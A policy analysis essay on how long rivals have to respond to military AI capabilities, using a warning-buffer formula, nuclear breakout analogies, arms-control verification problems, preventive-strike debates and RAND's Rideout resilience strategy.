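A country could still win a limited war without neutralising its enemy's nuclear weapons. According to MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 RAND study of AI in conventional war examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

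ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's clearest example, a model in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones. The best-known such model, Lanchester's square law, dates from the First World War and measures a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 500 advanced drones faced the 950, each would have to be about 3.6 times as effective to match them ((950 ÷ 500)²). The law assumes that every drone can find and attack any other, so good hiding or jamming would reduce the advantage of numbers.

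If quantity does become more important, the country with the most factories may defeat the one with the best AI model. That would be a problem for the United States, which delivered only hundreds of drones through Replicator by its deadline and depends on China for many parts. Fearon similarly suspects that the greatest military benefit of AGI may go to whoever uses it to make their defence industry radically more efficient. That requires companies, officials and armed services to change how they work, and although an AI can recommend changes, they have to carry them out themselves.

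AI could help a country find its rival's nuclear forces, or help the rival hide them. It can search more images for a missile launcher, but it can also generate false signals and coordinate decoys. Amadori and colleagues list "fog-of-war machines", which would make battlefield information untrustworthy, among possible AI weapons. Mitre expects AGI to affect the contests between hiding and finding and between precision and mass, but doesn't predict which side will benefit.

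Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, and better sensors make that more dangerous. The side that gets AI first might have a brief opportunity to take territory. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, which it disputed with Armenia, but Armenia has no nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks a country could make such gains against a nuclear power only where the territory isn't vital to that power.

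Taiwan is the most worrying case. Fearon suggests that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American bases there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. The United States could respond by moving more of its conventional missiles onto submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, which are hard to find for the same reasons as those that carry nuclear weapons. If it didn't do so in time, China might win the war with every American nuclear weapon still intact, and the United States would have to decide whether Taiwan was worth the risk of using them.

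## Whether the gap gives rivals time to respond

The time that armed forces spend on data, integration, factories and training to turn general-purpose AI into military capability might give a rival time to respond. Whether it does depends on how much of the work the rival can see and how long its response takes. The United States, for example, could make its missiles in the western Pacific harder for China to hit, but only if it noticed the danger early enough.

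### Three warning buffers

A simple formula for the warning buffer, B, keeps these things apart:

B = L − D − R

The time a rival has to spare is B = L − D − R, where L is the time from the first visible sign of a new capability until it is usable, D is the delay before the rival recognises what the sign means, and R is the time the rival then needs to respond. If B is positive, the rival's response is ready before the capability is usable, and if B is negative, its size is how long the rival has to face the capability without a response.

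The table applies the formula to three cases, in months. The values of D and R are assumptions, chosen only to show how the formula works.

| Case | L | D (assumed) | R (assumed) | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new fleet of autonomous drones | 36 (assumed) | 6 | 18 | +12 |
| A new model in an existing platform | 4 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| A new model for cyber operations | 0.7 | 0 | 3 | −2.3 |

The 36-month figure for the fleet falls between the two years in which Replicator delivered hundreds of drones and the four and a half years Ukraine took to get AI guidance to ordinary units. The four-month figure is near the upper estimate for replacing Claude in Maven. The 0.7-month figure is the time between the announcement of Claude Mythos and its reported use at the NSA, which was at most three weeks.

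In the drone fleet case, the rival has a comfortable buffer, but B would fall to zero if the rival's intelligence service took 18 months to recognise the programme instead of six. In the cyber case, B is negative even though the rival is assumed to understand the announcement on the day it appears, so better intelligence can't help. The rival would have to repair its networks within three weeks, or have repaired them already.

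A negative buffer is less worrying for an upgrade than for a new capability. Anyone who read about the 2018 protests at Google had almost eight years to prepare for AI-assisted targeting before the attack on Iran, although adding Claude to Maven and using it in that war took only sixteen months. Decoys and mobile launchers that worked against the older system would still be somewhat useful against the new one. The upgrade is dangerous if it makes those defences fail, but outsiders would find it hard to judge whether it does.

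The release of a new model is therefore a poor starting point for measuring how long rivals have to respond. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warned that a three-month lead in models can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using them. A rival that tracked only the test scores of new models would miss the platform already in place to use them.

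### Centrifuges and breakout time

Governments already make this sort of estimate for nuclear weapons. A state has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb fairly soon but hasn't done so. Enriching uranium is a slow and conspicuous step that takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Breakout time is how long the plant would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

A country with a mature targeting platform has already done most of the work of fielding a new model when the model comes out. A state that has enriched uranium to 20 percent is in a similar position. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units of work, so a plant that does 5,000 units a year needs about a year. If the state already has enough uranium at 20 percent, about nine-tenths of that work is done, and the plant can do the remaining 500 units in just over five weeks.

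Breakout time leaves out the work of building the bomb and fitting it to a missile. But outsiders can revise the estimate when inspectors count more centrifuges, and they have no equivalent measure for military AI.

Computing power is the nearest thing to a visible measure of AI capability. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. He also explains that this measure won't last, because developers keep getting more out of the same computing power, and a finished model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run.

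Observers can also learn little from chips about what a model is for. The same cluster may serve shoppers, scientists and an intelligence agency. Enriched uranium has civilian uses too, but few, and a power station doesn't need uranium enriched to 90 percent. Military work on a language model may begin only after training, when engineers connect it to sensors and headquarters on a closed network.

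Daley points out that inspectors get no warning if they learn of a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model.

### How much of the work is visible

Some kinds of specialised work are much easier to see than others. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Work | What an outsider might notice | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Factories, orders for motors and batteries | High |
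| Training and doctrine | New courses, manuals and exercises | High, but late |
| Testing | Live trials, though not simulations | Medium |
| Procurement | Budgets, contracts and public notices | Medium |
| Data | Labelling contracts, but rarely the data | Low |
| Integration | Very little on a closed network | Low |

A fleet of drones needs everything in the table, so a rival gets several chances to notice it. Putting a new model into an existing platform may need only some testing, a contract amendment and integration, which makes it both quicker and harder for a rival to notice.

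The United States and China don't get equal warning of each other's progress. American officials testify in public, Congress publishes budgets, and reporters find out about delays. Beijing could have followed most of Replicator's problems in the press. Outsiders could learn from the PLA's procurement notices what some of its units wanted, but not what they received. D in the formula is therefore probably longer for Washington than for Beijing.

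Rivals may also see the work without understanding it. A new data-labelling contract could be for targeting, maintenance or medical records. Even if a rival guesses the purpose correctly, it can't infer from that how well the system works, and armies often don't know how well their own systems work.

### The arms control dead zone

States could shorten D by agreeing to inspect one another. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why that would be unusually hard with AI. They sort technologies by distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and by integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

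Low distinguishability means that inspectors have to look closely. High integration means that they learn a great deal about other things while they look.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range ballistic missiles: inspectors can check limits from a distance | Warships: outsiders can count them without going aboard |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: close inspection gives away little else | AI and cyber weapons: close inspection gives away a lot |

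Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone" for arms control. They examined 24 weapon technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone. Nuclear inspections are possible because a visit to a power station reveals almost nothing about a country's tanks or fighter aircraft. An inspector checking whether a logistics model was also used to plan air strikes might need its code, its data and a record of its use. These could reveal how the army moves its fuel and where it would run short.

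Daley describes how the same problem limited an earlier agreement. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

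AI could make this worse, because better analysis lets a rival learn more secrets from the same inspection. A data centre's power use and chip failures, for example, might reveal how fast a laboratory runs its experiments. The inspected state would then want to release less data, which would leave more doubt about cheating and lead the other side to demand more access.

Daley still thinks the United States and China might be able to reach a limited agreement to declare large training runs in advance, without capping them, so that each would get some warning. But a state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to sign, since the warning would help only its rival. Daley also wants the inspected state to be able to check exactly what information leaves its data centres, but nobody has shown that this works against a determined government.

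Converting civilian systems to military use may be hard to detect, but it isn't yet as fast as Vaynman and Volpe expect it to become. They predict that armies will be able to do it in hours instead of months, as models retrain for new tasks. Ukrainian engineers, who have had more practice than anyone, need several weeks to a month to fit one company's guidance kit to a new type of drone.

### Marking the military systems

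Vaynman and Volpe think that limiting AI itself is hopeless, so they propose making military AI easier to recognise. They take encouragement from the history of rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed space rockets and nuclear missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. This made the two uses easy to tell apart, although neither government made the change to help the other's spies.

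An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could do something similar on purpose. Its members might put a digital watermark in every military system, run these systems on distinctive chips and isolated networks, or require them to produce reasoning that a person can check. Only countries that accepted the same rules could buy the members' military AI. Companies might join to avoid losing government customers. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales.

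But a watermark would do little for early warning, because outsiders can't see it without access to the system and a state that wanted to cheat would leave it out. Special chips and separate buildings are more promising because they leave physical traces. Vaynman and Volpe accept that a cartel could work only if cheating brought a small or short-lived advantage. A cartel is therefore least likely to work for the capabilities that rivals would fear most.

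The Pentagon's 30-day rule encourages the armed forces to use the same models as everyone else, as soon as possible after release. This saves money and time, but it also gives rivals good reason to count an American company's new model as a military one as soon as they see that it is finished.

### Why the gap may shrink

The values of L in the first table come from the recent past, and several things could reduce them. Once a platform exists, each new model needs much less work than the first. AI agents could also shorten one of the least visible parts of the job by writing the code that connects a model to sensors and databases.

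Governments can also waive their own rules. Ukraine shortened L by roughly one to two years during the war by approving unmanned systems faster, without any improvement in technology. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could do some of this in peacetime. Steckler expects a total war against a country like China to do much more. Budgets would pass quickly, opposition to military AI would mostly vanish, and officers attached to older methods would change their minds once those methods started losing battles. The United States set up a War Production Board with sweeping powers over industry within weeks of Pearl Harbor in 1941.

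A rival therefore can't safely plan around the average peacetime delay. The gap could close fastest in a crisis, when the rival would most want it to stay open. A careful defence ministry would assume that L is close to its shortest plausible value.

Under the formula, the buffer shrinks even if AI speeds up both sides equally, because the time it takes to recognise the danger doesn't change. For the drone fleet, halving both L and R while keeping the six months for recognition gives 18 − 6 − 9, so the buffer falls from twelve months to three. Dividing both by four gives 9 − 6 − 4.5, and the buffer becomes slightly negative.

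AI can also help rivals detect a new programme by searching satellite images and contracts. But part of the delay is political. An analyst may spot a programme in a week and then spend half a year persuading ministers to fund a response.

### What will still take time

Steckler's account also gives good reasons to expect that L won't fall to zero. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first aircraft arrived 15 months later. Ukraine then needed several more months before it could use them consistently, and in that time it lost aircraft in crashes linked to pilot error. It took this long even though the F-16 had been in service for decades and Ukraine was desperate for it.

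Training time varies widely by machine. American operators of larger drones train for at least a year before flying real missions. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot of a small FPV drone needs roughly three months to become minimally effective, while a new US Army course lasts three weeks. Autonomy should reduce the skill required, but someone still has to maintain the drones, keep them from hitting friendly aircraft and assign radio frequencies.

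Militaries don't always move quickly when the need is urgent, either. American troops in Iraq asked urgently for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. The Army and Marine Corps took several years to start seriously rewriting their doctrine for fighting insurgents. Both wars had plenty of money and public attention at first, but neither threatened the survival of the United States, so they are imperfect evidence about a total war.

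When armies do rush equipment into service, it may not work. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before testing was finished, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire. Such a weapon is usable by a loose standard, but it threatens a rival less than one would expect from its delivery date.

Parts are the hardest constraint to remove. Ukraine has spent years trying to end its dependence on Chinese drone components and hasn't finished, even though it is at war. An American effort to build millions of drones would face the same shortage of batteries, rare earths and older types of chips. China would also easily notice the effort, since it sells many of those parts.

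The enemy's reaction can add to the delay. Ukraine had its first defence against Russia's autonomous Molniya drones within about two months of their first trials. An army that tests a new weapon in combat lets its enemy start preparing a defence, so it may have to choose between learning how the weapon performs and keeping it secret. Fearon's argument about disarming strikes relies on a similar exchange between attacker and defender.

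These constraints apply mainly to machines and large organisations. Hardly any of them apply to a new model inside an existing platform, or to a cyber model at an agency with skilled hackers. The gap is likely to shrink unevenly, to weeks or days for some software and to years for a large fleet.

### What leaders believe

Having time to respond affects a rival's behaviour only if its leaders believe they have it, so a government that wrongly believes it has six months left will act on that belief. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, assumes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI won't appear before the 2030s and that countries will then need more than a few years to integrate it widely into their economies, armed forces and decision-making. But he thinks the actual timing matters less for the risk of war than what leaders expect.

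Other analysts share Mueller's view of the pace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects advanced AI to arrive in many small, uneven steps. He expects many of its advantages to take years to become tangible, because scientists have to check discoveries and factories have to make products. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and might fail.

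These views are reasonable for whole economies and armed forces, but a rival may worry about something narrower. The NSA could start using Mythos without first integrating it widely. If a state fears one particular use of AI, such as an attack on its nuclear command network, the years needed to reorganise the rest of the other side's armed forces won't reassure it.

Evidence from exercises supports Mueller's point about beliefs. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a series of RAND games about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

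Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, considers the uncertain period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival. States that don't know what a rival has or intends tend to assume the worst. She cites the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, when each knew little about the other's forces and limits. To shorten the uncertain period, she proposes developing AGI faster and more openly, with published test results and public information about computing power.

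In the formula, openness helps the rival by reducing D, but speed hurts it by reducing L. If faster development cut the drone fleet's L from 36 months to 24, the buffer would fall from twelve months to six even if perfect openness eliminated the six months of D. Kreps is more concerned about misunderstandings than about preparation time, and she may be right that openness would prevent some of them. But her argument supports openness much better than it supports speed. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that racing already makes companies cut corners on safety and that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

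### Time to respond and time to strike

A rival can also use its warning time to attack. In 2015, Iran and six world powers agreed on limits that kept Iran's breakout time at about a year. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Other countries could observe the plants well enough to negotiate limits on them and to target them.

The formula shows when an attack becomes tempting. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new capability has an L of 36 months and a D of six, and that the rival would need 48 months to build a defence. Its buffer is −18 months. But if it could prepare a strike on the factories and data centres in three months, it would have 27 months to carry it out (36 − 6 − 3). The rival would then have plenty of time to attack but not enough to defend itself. If it could build its defence in 18 months, waiting would be much safer.

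In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three ways AGI might lead to a preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find that a state would be more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining a monopoly.

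The state that is behind has more to fear, but it would have to act on doubtful evidence against an opponent that might already be stronger. A state with a monopoly on AGI would at least know its own capabilities, and might expect AGI to help it win. In that case, the buffer is the time the leader has to act before its rival catches up.

The newsletter Import AI concludes from this research that telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but that leaders who believe it may also be more willing to attack. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential. He admits that the government has fairly little influence over this, because companies raising money have strong reasons to make large claims.

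Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would make the threat of attack official. They proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", under which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, and the fear of sabotage is supposed to stop anyone from trying. Mazarr objects that AI progress comes in many steps, so there is no obvious point at which to attack. He argues that each side would examine the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity, and a mistake could start a war. He also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

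The idea of a preventive strike has nevertheless entered the policy debate. A CNAS report recommends that American officials use an exercise to determine when and how they might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the same report as suggesting attacks on data centres, and notes that the idea has been widely criticised as reckless. Planning an exercise is a much smaller step than planning a war, but Chinese officials can read both documents and may not give that difference much weight.

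A strike on data centres would be a poor way to remove an existing military capability, because the owner could have copies of the model elsewhere and would still have its platform, data and trained staff. An early attack on chips and training runs would do more damage, but that is when the attacker would be least sure that it faced a serious threat. Sabotage and cyberattacks are more plausible than missiles because the attacker might hope to stay hidden. For the same reason, Mueller thinks threats of retaliation would do less to prevent them.

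China might not want to strike. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to use them better. A government with that plan would see the gap between a model and a fielded capability as its best opportunity to catch up, and destroying American laboratories would leave it with less to copy.

### Riding out the race

RAND's "Rideout" strategy is meant to make a country safer even if it doesn't know how long the gap is. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take the idea from the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they change. The strategy isn't meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

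In the formula, Rideout mostly reduces R, the rival's response time. If preparation cut R from 48 months to 24 in the last example, the rival's buffer would rise from −18 months to +6, even without inspections or better intelligence. Some measures, such as spare communications, dispersed missiles and networks that keep working after a break-in, can be ready before any warning comes. These are especially useful against cyber models, since no realistic warning would leave enough time to start from nothing.

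Defensive measures, such as a second power supply for a data centre, also frighten a rival less than most weapons do. Mazarr's similar proposal adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He doesn't expect promises to be enough on their own, because the two governments trust each other so little.

A country has to pay for most of its resilience in advance. Mueller warns that an attacker can choose whichever weak point the defender has left, so protecting half the targets may achieve little. Stricter security can also slow the research it protects. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure, and they may not want to pay for spare capacity against an attack that might never come.
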